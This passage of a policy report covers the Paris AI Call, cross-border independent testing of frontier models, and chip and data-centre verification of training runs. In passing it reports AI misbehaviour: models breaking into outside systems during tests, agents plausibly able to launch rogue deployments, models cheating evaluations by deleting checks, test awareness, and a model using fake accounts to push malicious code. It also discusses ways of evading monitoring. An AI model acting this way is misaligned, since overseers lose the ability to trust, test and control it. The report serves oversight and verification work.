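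The most important companies missing are Google and Meta, whose models had both broken into outside systems during tests. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek are not on either list. The Canadian list also has four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero and the French research institute Ifri.

### The dispute over a voluntary text

President Macron described the outcome generously. In a post that Stanciuc quotes, he announced "commitments from all" ("des engagements de tous") on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and making developers accountable. The Call supports the general direction, but at least one government at the meeting, the United States, did not sign it. Under the Call, evaluations need to be independent only "where appropriate" and public only where the findings are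 not sensitive.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call has no means of enforcement. The same article points out that the Call lacks shared risk limits. The Call's text supports both criticisms.

A shared risk limit would forbid all signatories from doing certain things, such as releasing a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Without one, two developers could run the same test and get the same alarming score, and one could cancel its launch while the other went ahead, without either breaking its promises. The common evaluation framework would help people notice this but would not prevent it. The argument in June over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was hard to settle for much the same reason.

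The Paris Call has no penalties, no complaints procedure and no date on which signatories must report back. National regulators can punish a company that breaks their own standards, but they could do that before the Call. A signatory that ignored the Call's other commitments would risk bad publicity.

One argument for starting with voluntary cooperation is speed. The Call refers to "tangible and immediate results" and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Macron's post likewise says that everyone's commitment guarantees safety. Governments usually need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and companies cannot join one, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign the Call on the day of the meeting. Binding rules may also be easier to write later if the signatories have first agreed on how to test models and classify incidents.

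This is a decent argument for the first commitment, because common tests have to exist before anyone can make them compulsory. It is weaker for alerts, because the signatories put off even agreeing on a contact point and a reporting deadline, which would have required no new science.

The United States, Google and Meta, whose signatures were most needed, stayed out despite the softer wording. Defenders might also say that such wording attracts more signatures, and a stricter text might have lost OpenAI and Anthropic too. But both companies already accept some outside testing and work under the EU's code of practice, which is stricter on incident reports.

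The public repository will be an early indication of how seriously the signatories take the Call. Unlike most of the other promises, it can be checked without an inspector, because anyone can see whether the repository exists, which companies have contributed, and whether they have published results or only methods.

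## Independent testing of AI models across borders

The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Government testing bodies have worked on common methods since 2024, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The European Commission also has the legal power to demand access to models. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about a model than they could two years ago. But a test result from one G7 country has no formal standing in another, and what the result proves is often unclear.

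### How a test becomes evidence

Suppose a government wants to know how good a new model is at finding security holes in software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators with questions like this one. It deals with automated tests, in which a program or another language model marks the answers. An evaluator who followed it would go through roughly these steps:

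1. Write down, before testing, what the test is meant to show. "The model is safe" is no use here. "The model solves fewer than a tenth of these hacking tasks" is, because it could turn out to be false.
2. Get access to the model, and record the exact version and whether its safeguards were on. A model that refuses to attack a network may still know how to.
3. Choose the tasks. They have to be hard enough to tell strong models from weak ones, and preferably secret.
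4. Find out how to get the model to do its best, for example by rewording the instructions or letting it reason for longer. The Network suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, then 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the set-up, and keeping 20 to 30 percent back for the final score. Evaluators who adjust the set-up on the same tasks they report will tend to overrate the model.
5. Run each task several times, because a model's answers vary. If a model succeeds at a task in 30 percent of attempts, a single attempt will miss the ability 70 percent of the time, while ten attempts will miss it about 3 percent of the time.
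6. Score the answers. If a language model does the marking, people have to check a representative sample of its marks.
7. Read the transcripts and keep full logs. Models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or deleting a check that they would have failed.
8. Report the result with its margin of error.

A developer that has supplied anything confidential usually also gets to read the report first and redact parts of it. A reader who sees the verdict but not the evidence has to trust the evaluator. This is still better than trusting the developer, which profits from a good result.

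The guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, or tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, nor does it explain how to interpret results. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved agents doing things nobody had asked for, so an evaluator could follow the whole guide and learn little about that danger. The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first, and it may cover the other kinds later.

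Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could prove wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. But the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An outsider could confirm that the employees gave those answers, but a laboratory in Tokyo could not repeat the survey and compare results, as it could with a test.

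### What each kind of access can confirm

| Access | What an evaluator can confirm | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface or downloadable weights | What the released model does on the evaluator's own tests | Internal models, and whether the company ran any tests |
| A model before its release | Whether it has a dangerous ability while there is still time to fix it | Whether customers will get the same version, and how staff already use the model |
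| Internal records, such as training data, logs and monitoring alerts | Whether the company's public account matches its files | Records that the company did not hand over |
| Staff | How people made a decision, and which records to ask for | What staff do not know or will not discuss |

Testing through public access is useful to governments that don't trust each other because it requires nobody's agreement. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen without company involvement, according to its list of assessments. But public access is dependable only for models that people can download. In June 2026, the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off foreign users within days of the models' release.

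Outside testers have commonly had access to models before release for some time, and OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. But testers often got only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a research organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, offers the service it recommends. Its argument is still sound, because an evaluator who arrives at the end cannot see what a model did inside the company months before.

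Evaluators can learn things from a company's internal records that they cannot learn by chatting with its models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies that run without the company's permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

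Records also allow a comparison of what a company publishes with what it says internally. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of that report and added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was not false, but most readers would have taken it to mean a lower figure than that.

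### The International Network

Governments set up the International Network in November 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy belong only through the EU. The United Kingdom and Germany issued their own statement on AI safety cooperation on 30 June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, the Network's British member.

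The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name, towards the science of measuring AI. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported. Removing the word "safety" from the name probably made the Network easier for some governments to support. The new name also describes fairly well the work members had already been doing to compare methods.

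The Network has no formal power over developers or its own members. It can't make a developer hand over a model, license an evaluator or require Canada to accept a result from Singapore. In a press release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), the British institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, described the aim as "supporting partners" to develop rigorous and practical tests.

### Three joint tests

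The members have nevertheless tested models together, which is the best available evidence on whether laboratories in different countries can get comparable results.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran their first exercise in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. According to the network, they then compared their methods, debugged the code together and discussed how differences between the methods had affected the results. Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model merely because their software or the wording of their tests differs.

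The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The testers gave two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Malay and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. Both people and a language model marked the answers.

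The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the human and automated markers did not always agree. This matters for any plan to share results, because a British team's tests in English do not show that a model is equally safe for someone who uses it in Japanese. If the automated marker is less reliable in Japanese, running the same software in Tokyo will not reliably show whether the model is equally safe either.

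In July 2025 the members published a third exercise, on AI agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members concentrated on how to test agents rather than on ranking models. An agent takes many steps, so small differences in its tools or time limit can add up in a way they don't with a multiple-choice question.

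The United States is not on the Australian government's list of participants in the second exercise or the AI Security Institute's list for the third. All nine other members took part in both. Most leading developers are American, so the country whose cooperation matters most for access has the least experience of testing with the others.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The deepest access in 2026 came from companies, not governments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Both companies also refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

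Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

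A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

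| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
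| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | It writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's programme "much more restrictive" than the access Altman had promised, and Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more. However, Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but considers Goodfire's part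 closer to contract work.

METR's first results from Anthropic show that deeper access doesn't guarantee that an assessor can publish the evidence it sees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them.

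Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report. Wider access gives a company more to redact, so it may improve an evaluator's verdict while the public sees a smaller share of the reasons for it.

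*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough for its assessments to count. The main reasons given are that METR has too few staff, that its people are socially close to those they assess, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. It accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to models.

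Gyges wrote before METR's team had published anything, and one of its findings counts somewhat against him. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR would have left out the second conclusion if it were merely being polite. Gyges's point about authority still holds, since Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Other G7 governments are not parties to these contracts, so a regulator in Rome sees only the published version.

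### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

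Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and ask for source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI have no comparable legal powers.

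The Commission has used these powers cautiously so far. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Commission is not yet known to have forced a company to hand over a model for testing.

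The law may also not cover internal testing, where the summer's incidents happened. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond its reach. If they are right, the Commission can compel access to a model on sale in Europe but not to the unreleased one that broke out of a test network. METR may be able to see that model, even though it has no legal power. Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI would probably force the Commission, and perhaps the courts, to take a position on the exemption.

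Regulators with legal power also need people who know how to test a frontier model. The Commission's AI Office gets technical help from METR, which also works with the British institute and inside both companies, so regulators and companies are drawing on the same small group of experts.

### Why a good result is not proof of safety

If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. For a model that people use millions of times a day, a 1 percent failure rate would still mean tens of thousands of failures daily. The estimate also assumes that the runs resemble real use, but evaluators can't anticipate everything that users will ask for.

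Developers also retrain models and adjust their safeguards after testing, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The same model can perform differently depending on which company's servers run it, so the Network recommends recording the provider as well as the version. A certificate for a model would therefore need to name one version in one configuration, and someone would have to decide how large an update can be before it lapses.

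The most awkward problem is that some models recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-launch version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The paper also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

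The 96 percent does not show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, since it might have behaved well anyway. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test affected its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found such signs in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic does not say how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

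Even experts testing the same model can disagree about what the results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that during a British test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have known they were being tested. Improved training would be good news about how the models behave in ordinary use, but if they knew about the test, its results would no longer show this.

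### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, France, for example, would accept a British test of a model instead of repeating it. Governments already do this for many products, through accredited laboratories that follow common standards. To do the same for AI, the G7 members would need four things, and they are much closer to having some than others.

Work on common protocols is the most advanced. The Network's guide covers automated tests, the joint exercises have exposed many of the practical problems, and the EU's code of practice already requires a developer's evaluations to be reproducible. The members would still have to agree on protocols for agents and for several languages, and on what to do with a score, which the Paris Call leaves open.

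Secure access is harder, because a laboratory that tests dangerous models is a good target for thieves and could cause accidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR, and in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident, and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If one of the best-funded government laboratories had to do this, a newer one in another country would need a lot of help before a developer could reasonably send it an unreleased model. It would also need an assurance that Washington would not cut off its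 foreign staff halfway through testing.

Nobody yet accredits AI evaluators for the G7. Anthropic has its own criteria for evaluators, including expertise and a ban on holding shares in the company. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. These are useful starting points, but an accreditation body would also need the power to reject evaluators the companies like and protect those they dislike. It would also have to decide how much social closeness to allow in a field where almost everyone qualified has worked with everyone else.

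Dispute settlement is the least developed part of cross-border testing. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the foundation's safety committee. That is reasonable for a contract but would not satisfy a foreign government. A third laboratory could settle simple disputes about scores by rerunning the test from the logs. This would not have resolved the argument between Anthropic and the British institute, because the two agreed on what Mythos 5 had done but differed on why its successors behaved better. Governments would need a rule for such cases, such as giving a good result less weight when the model shows signs of recognising the test.

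The G7 governments could start by accepting one another's scores on a few agreed tests of released models, with the logs attached, while each still decides for itself what to allow. The Network's members already have most of the tools for this. It would be a much smaller step than accepting another country's verdict that an unreleased model is safe. Accepting such a verdict would require internal records, interviews with staff and confidence that the model did not behave differently because it was being tested, and no G7 government can yet guarantee all of that even for its own assessments.

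## Technical checks on chips, data centres and training runs

Testing a model cannot show that its developer has declared every model it trained. Researchers working on that problem mostly start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, usually for months. A group of states could, for example, agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, though no known G7 text contains such a rule. Inspectors could soon start checking compliance by counting chips and interviewing staff. They could not yet reliably check what the chips compute, because the equipment for that exists only in simulations, laboratories and small pilots.

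*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, argues that computing power is practical to monitor because frontier training depends on it and large clusters are easier to see than data or algorithms. The computing power used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Baker and colleagues considered other resources less practical to track, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that accounting for them would require much more intrusive searches.

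### What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

With 30,000 chips this takes 96 days, and with 10,000 it takes more than nine months.

The estimated length of a training run depends on how efficiently the chips are assumed to work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as if it never had to wait for data or for other chips. At that speed, the same 30,000 chips would finish in 39 days. Inspectors should probably assume this higher speed, since a very efficient cheater could otherwise fit a secret run into a period that looked too short for one.

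A state that wanted to get around the rule would have four options, which correspond to the four things Baker and colleagues think a verifier must check:

1. declare the run but lie about it, for example by understating its size;
2. declare it honestly but break some other requirement, such as a compulsory safety test;
3. carry out a secret run on chips it has declared;
4. carry out a secret run on chips nobody knows about.

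A sensible cheater chooses the method least likely to be detected, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres, for example, does not help inspectors find a hidden one.

### What each check finds and what it gives away

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require of the state being inspected. Some need no cooperation, some need access to sites or people, and some need special hardware. The checks below follow roughly that order.

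| Check | What it can detect | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power-grid data | Large sites missing from the declarations | Little beyond a site's location and size | Usable now, but weak against ordinary-looking sites |
| Chip inventories and sales tracking | Chips missing from the list | Who owns how many chips | Feasible for new chips if manufacturers cooperate; older chips may be untraceable |
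| Site inspections | Missing or extra chips, and signs of tampering | The layout of the site and any sensitive work nearby | Could start at once, with permission to enter |
| Power and current sensors | Training disguised as other work | When chips are busy, and roughly what they are doing | Simulations and laboratory tests |
| Workload records | Secret or mislabelled work on declared chips | Models, code, data and research plans, unless encrypted | Detailed proposals |
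| Re-running part of a computation | False records | The sampled code, data and weights, unless it happens in a sealed facility | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Anything the staff know about | Whatever a person reveals | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |

### Counting chips and finding sites

In the simplest site inspection Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay there. A more advanced alternative is for chips to report their location remotely.

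In Shavit's design, inspectors check the serial number on each chip they select to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold it, and they look for physical tampering. If the owner does not want inspectors in the building, it can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that future inspections would reveal less.

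Inspectors also need to know how many chips they should expect to find. Shavit suggests tracking chips from the factory, because only a few plants make the most advanced ones. This works better for future chips than for existing ones. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that governments might not be able to locate many of them.

Satellites and electricity data can help find some of the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts and finds that a site of that size blends in with other buildings. The run in the example would draw about 30 megawatts, and a state could split it between three such sites. Satellite images are therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for proving that a country has no hidden data centres.

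### Checking what the declared chips did

Shavit proposed a way to check training runs using the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model it is working on. It also stores a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the snapshot.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
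3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts.
4. The two sides re-run parts of the training in a secure setting, to confirm that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

The main weakness of this design is that inspectors have to trust the chip. American inspectors might have to trust chips from Huawei, and Chinese inspectors might have to trust chips from Nvidia. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect new security features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

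Many recent chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used it in a demonstration. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably adequate for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

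Much of the recent work has therefore gone into devices outside the chip. Harack and colleagues estimate that developers could design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused effort. They can also be made with older manufacturing methods, which makes it easier for both sides to inspect them or build them together.

#### Power and current

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether a power meter could detect this rhythm when the operator claimed to be running only finished models. With at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, with a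 false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. At its best, it hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

In small-scale training, an operator hiding this way also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. If the same increase applied at full scale, the 96-day run would take between 186 and 354 days, but nobody has shown that the increase stays the same for much larger models.

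Some evidence also comes from real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compared the electric current flowing into chips with what their declared work should have drawn, and caught all 188 hidden episodes of training. Even with that result, the method could still miss about 1.6 percent of such episodes in the long run. More seriously, it needs an honest baseline recording of the declared work, and an operator who corrupts that recording can defeat it.

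#### Network traffic

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world are cheap because relatively little data flows there. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they would add less than 0.01 percent to the site's upfront cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic between the chips inside are harder to install and would probably have to be phased in.

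*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a cluster, without requiring both sides to trust the same chip. It estimates that a demonstration would take a small team a few months. The device would show whether the traffic matched the declarations, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

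#### Records and re-running

The fingerprints are useful only if there are records to compare them with. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data for every piece of work. Companies would publish only totals, such as the share of compute that goes to research, and auditors would check them against the detailed logs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every proposal to slow AI development, short of switching chips off, needs such records. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on compute that nobody was monitoring.

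Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. Auditors could then tell whether a company had shifted a third of its computing away from research. The audits would be much less useful for the rule about training runs, because 6 percent of a company's 500,000 chips is 30,000, enough for the entire secret run.

To catch smaller lies, inspectors can take a sample of the records and repeat the computations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, describes one design. Network taps capture evidence of what the chips did, and the operator hands over fingerprints of its records at the time, so it cannot change them later without getting caught. After that, a random draw determines which records to check. The checks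 run on computers with no outside connection, which report little more than whether the records match. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out the same approach, in which the inspector tests a random subset without seeing the rest.

These computers would have to be kept where neither side could tamper with them. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build, run and guard together. Secrecy would also protect the inspectors, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons could contain dangerous information.

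Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation because they round numbers differently, so an inspector who sees a mismatch cannot tell whether it comes from rounding or cheating. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding differences exactly. The paper is about inference, which means running a finished model, so it does not show whether the same can be done for training.

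Repeating a whole training run to check it would take far too much computing. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking whether researchers trained a model as they claimed, needs 1.7 to 2.3 times the computing time of retraining a 300,000-parameter model, mainly because it includes a full training run. At that rate, checking the run in the example would take around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But once the preparation is done, re-running ten segments of one submission takes at most 1.4 seconds. These models are more than a million times smaller than a large modern one, so the ratio between full checks and spot checks is more informative than the times.

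### How far random checks go

Suppose a state has declared 3 million chips and keeps one record per chip per day. A secret run on 30,000 of those chips would make 1 percent of the records false while it lasted. If an inspector checks 300 random records from that period, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the inspector would find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time.

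Three hundred checks can be enough for about 290 million records because the number needed depends on the share of records that are false, and hardly at all on how many records there are. If the state had 30 million chips, hiding the same run would mean falsifying only 0.1 percent of the records. The inspector would then have a 26 percent chance of finding a false record with 300 checks, and would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent.

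The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Every chip is on the list. This matters most. If the secret run uses 30,000 chips that nobody declared, all the records are true, and the inspector could check every one of them without finding anything.
- The operator fixes the records before the inspector chooses, and cannot predict or influence the choice.
- A check always recognises a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95 to about 78 percent.
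- True records never look false. If 1 percent of them do, an inspector who makes 300 checks on a completely honest state will find about three suspicious records.

That last problem could cause a diplomatic crisis over nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response in which inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate further or demand more intrusive checks, and only later propose partial penalties or ask for a data centre to pause operations.

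Shavit's own estimates allow for chips that have not saved any snapshots. If chips save one every ten days on average, about 95 percent will have at least one after 30 days. An inspector would need to check about 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 chips, or about 6,000 a year across a stock of 10 million, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP (slightly larger than the one in the example) within 30 days of its end.

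Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system. To catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate is encouraging, but it leaves out the technicians, the secure facilities and the cost of re-running computations. It also assumes that the chips have the right logging software.

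### What employees can reveal

Whistleblowers can help expose all four kinds of cheating, including a hidden data centre that no sensor can reach. A secret run on 30,000 chips would need engineers, technicians and managers for months, and any of them might talk. Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts.

Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and close to ready, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. They therefore recommend combining several layers of checking that can fail independently. Three of their six layers rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules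 on large-scale AI with a lot of redundancy, but expect that states could still get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the remaining problems.

### The pilots of 2026

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers signed a letter on slowing frontier AI development. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow it deliberately, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

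A few small teams are building some of the tools. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is working on a pilot with network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It hopes such systems could eventually confirm, for example, that a set of chips is running only finished models, or that a company is using a particular model that has passed certain tests.

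Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a startup, installs equipment to check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute then tries to break it, using methods such as faked power readings and hidden network routes. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing to publish the results even if the system fails. This arrangement is a better test than a demonstration by the builder, who has little reason to look for serious flaws.

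One of the project's targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 percent. At a site with 300,000 chips, an error of that size could hide a whole secret training run, so verifiers would need other evidence as well as power readings.

Lucid calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem and says the system is not good enough for a treaty. It also cites a progress report by Amodo, which rated the security of the re-running computers, the installation of network taps and physical audits as "not on track". Teams had not yet begun to attack re-running systems to find their weaknesses.

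The time estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Within 18 months, Lucid hopes to have a small system that has survived attack. Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months covers only devices outside the chip. Their longer estimate, for rules on what data centres compute, covers a whole verification system, such as one that combines these devices with a neutral data centre.

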